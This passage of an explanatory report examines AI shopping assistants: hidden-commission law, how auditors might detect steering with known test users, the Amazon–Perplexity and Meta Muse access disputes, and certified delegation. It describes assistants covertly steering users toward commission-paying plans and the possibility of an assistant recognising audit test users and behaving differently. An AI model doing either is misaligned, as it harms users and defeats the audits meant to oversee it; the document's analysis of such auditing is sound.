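Laws on hidden payments are mostly about deception, so they work best against a designer that makes a false promise. In 2020, for example, the Federal Trade Commission took action against LendEDU, a comparison website that called its student loan rankings objective but, according to the commission, sold the top places. An assistant advertised as impartial would be open to the same charge. An assistant whose designer promises nothing is harder to challenge, and it is unclear whether one that buys a single plan without showing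 a list provides "search results".

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. A mediocre phone plan probably does too little harm to count. The ban also fits assistants that persuade users better than assistants that choose for them, because an assistant that makes the choice itself doesn't need to distort the user's decision about which plan to take.

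A right to cancel applies no matter how the assistant made its choice, and the user doesn't have to prove that anyone steered her. But she has to notice the problem within 14 days. She may realize only during the first month that a plan has too little data, and may discover a high exit fee only when she tries to leave. The right also excludes flights and hotel bookings for specific dates, which are among the purchases people are most likely to delegate.

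### Auditing an assistant's choices

Nearly all of these rules depend on someone being able to detect steering, which may not be possible from the assistant's choices alone. An observer can learn something about a person's wishes from what she picks herself, but a choice the assistant makes for her also reflects its mistakes and its designer's aims.

Suppose an auditor sees that a phone plan assistant picked plan B for 87.5% of its users. An honest assistant would do this if plan B suited 87.5% of them. An assistant that steers with p = 0.75 would do it if plan B suited only half. The records would be identical, so collecting more of them would not help the auditor tell the assistants apart.

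In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) describes a similar problem for companies that want to know what their customers value. Two customers send their agents to book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. Even though both agents do their job perfectly, the hotel's owner can't tell from the bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or transport links.

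To test how serious this is, Gupta had two small versions of GPT-5.4 make choices for invented customers whose preferences were known. Gupta then audited the logged choices to try to infer which of two product improvements the customers would value more. One model made the best choice 73% of the time and the other 56%, but the audit was inconclusive in all 36 comparisons. It was just as inconclusive for a program that always made the best choice, so better assistants would not have solved the problem.

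When the models also reported each customer's most important preference, the audit reached a conclusion in three of nine comparisons for each model, compared with none when it used the same number of choices alone. When a simple program read the preferences directly from the customers' instructions, the audit settled seven. The customers were artificial, and some comparisons were inconclusive because the samples were small and the statistical method was cautious. Still, the results suggest that an auditor needs the user's original instructions as well as the list of purchases.

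The same difficulty arises when assistants influence how much people work. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) considers a government that can see what workers earn but not how an AI agent chose their hours. Two drivers may earn the same amount, one because she wants the money and the other because a platform's agent keeps assigning her shifts she would rather refuse. A tax that made both work slightly less would help the second driver in a way it would not help the first, but the government could not tell from their incomes which driver was which.

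In their laboratory test, Zhang and colleagues had five AI models choose among combinations of hours, income and fatigue, each with a score. Models told to serve the worker picked the highest-scoring combination in every run. When given conflicting instructions, Claude still mostly picked that combination, while GLM shifted mostly downwards, a small GPT model mostly upwards, and Qwen in both directions. An auditor who has studied one assistant therefore can't assume that another will respond the same way to the same commercial pressure.

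A better method is to send the assistant test users whose needs the auditor already knows, much as researchers sent trained auditors to human financial advisers. If plan A is best for every test user, an honest and accurate assistant always picks it. An assistant that steers with p = 0.75 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing ten tests. If p is 0.05, the auditor needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one steered pick. To separate steering from ordinary mistakes, the auditor can add test users for whom plan B is best and check whether the assistant wrongly picks the plan that pays commission more often than it wrongly picks the other.

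Even this can miss hidden steering if the assistant treats test users differently. Regulators learned in 2015 that the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A test user with no purchase history may be easy to recognise, so auditors would need realistic accounts, or real users willing to share their records. They would also have to repeat the tests after updates.

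### Amazon and outside assistants

A user who distrusts a shop's own assistant may want to use a different one. Whether she can is now a legal dispute, mainly between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users.

In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep its agents out of Amazon's store and accused it of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued a few days later, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to the law firm Cooley, the ruling means that an agent may break the law by entering an account against the website owner's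 wishes, even with the user's permission (*Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, first paused the injunction and then threw it out on August 4. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, which applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Comet browser runs on the user's own machine and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

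The court also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). It left its ruling in place in September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. In a footnote, they said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for Perplexity's users, since a user who accepts those terms and then sends an assistant may be the one who breaks them. He also expects courts to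 look closely at what each provider's software does.

That could matter for Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Meta runs Muse in its own cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so a court might decide that Meta accesses Amazon's computers in a way that Perplexity does not. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon, without waiting for such a ruling, asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and started to block the agent when Meta declined. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which now relies mainly on contract law.

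Amazon gives reasons other than protecting its income. It says that Muse does not identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' login details, and ignores the personal history that Amazon uses to choose which products to show. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep outside assistants away. It earned $68 billion from advertising in the previous year, about a tenth of its revenue, and software that goes straight to the best product bypasses sponsored listings. Amazon has put its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in its search bar, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Even if the security concerns are sincere, a ban on every outside agent goes further than they require. It also gives agents a reason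 not to identify themselves, because identified agents are easier to block.

Other retailers have made different choices. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the television shopping company QVC lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns fashion brands, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own assistant takes over the basket. Amazon's decision has the widest effect, because 59.7% of Americans' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on its website.

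Access benefits the user mainly by letting her leave an assistant that steers her. If Amazon's assistant steered her choice of phone contract with p = 0.75 and an outside one did so with p = 0.25, she would gain 1 per contract by switching. But an outside assistant may be no more loyal. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising, and opening Amazon to Muse would not prevent hidden steering by Muse.

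### Certified access for outside assistants

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a rule for disputes of this kind. They define a delegation right as a user's authority to let software use an account on her behalf. She can withdraw it at any time. The software can do only what she is already allowed to do, so the right gives it no claim to the platform's data or servers and no permission to bypass its security.

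They compare three ways to allocate control. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also wait until the user and the designer have put work into an assistant and then demand a share of the gain. If the user decides, the platform can't do this, but the designer may neglect risks to other people. Under certified delegation, which they favour, the platform must admit any assistant that meets checkable standards for matters such as authorisation, security, record-keeping and how often it contacts the site, and may refuse any that doesn't.

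Suppose an assistant takes 6 units to set up and produces a gain of 10 units. Without safety work, it causes 5 units of harm to other people. Safety work that takes 1 unit would prevent this harm.

- If the platform can block the assistant after it is set up and demand half the gain, the user and designer expect 5 back for their 6. They don't build it, and nobody gains anything.
- If the user has an unconditional right to send it, they build it without the safety work. They gain 4, other people lose 5, and the total is −1.
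- If only certified assistants have access, they do the safety work and gain 3, and nobody is harmed.

Zhang and Xu find a stronger case for user control where assistants add a lot of value, and for platform control where other people's privacy is at stake, as on a social network. Their simulations, including those scaled to online commerce, use assumed values, so any dollar figures they produce illustrate the argument rather than estimate the losses in Amazon's dispute or any other.

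Banks in the EU and the UK already follow a similar rule. With a customer's consent, a licensed payment company can start a payment from her account, and the bank may refuse only for objective reasons such as suspected fraud. No general right of this kind covers shopping accounts. In the US, the Ninth Circuit's ruling removed one legal obstacle to outside assistants but did not oblige Amazon to admit them.

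Certification on these terms would mainly protect platforms and third parties. An assistant could keep perfect records, follow every security rule, and still pick plan B for the commission. To protect users as well, a certifier could send the assistant test users with known needs and withdraw certification if it steered them toward plans that pay a commission. The designer would then risk losing access to every platform in the scheme, which could outweigh the income from many commissions.
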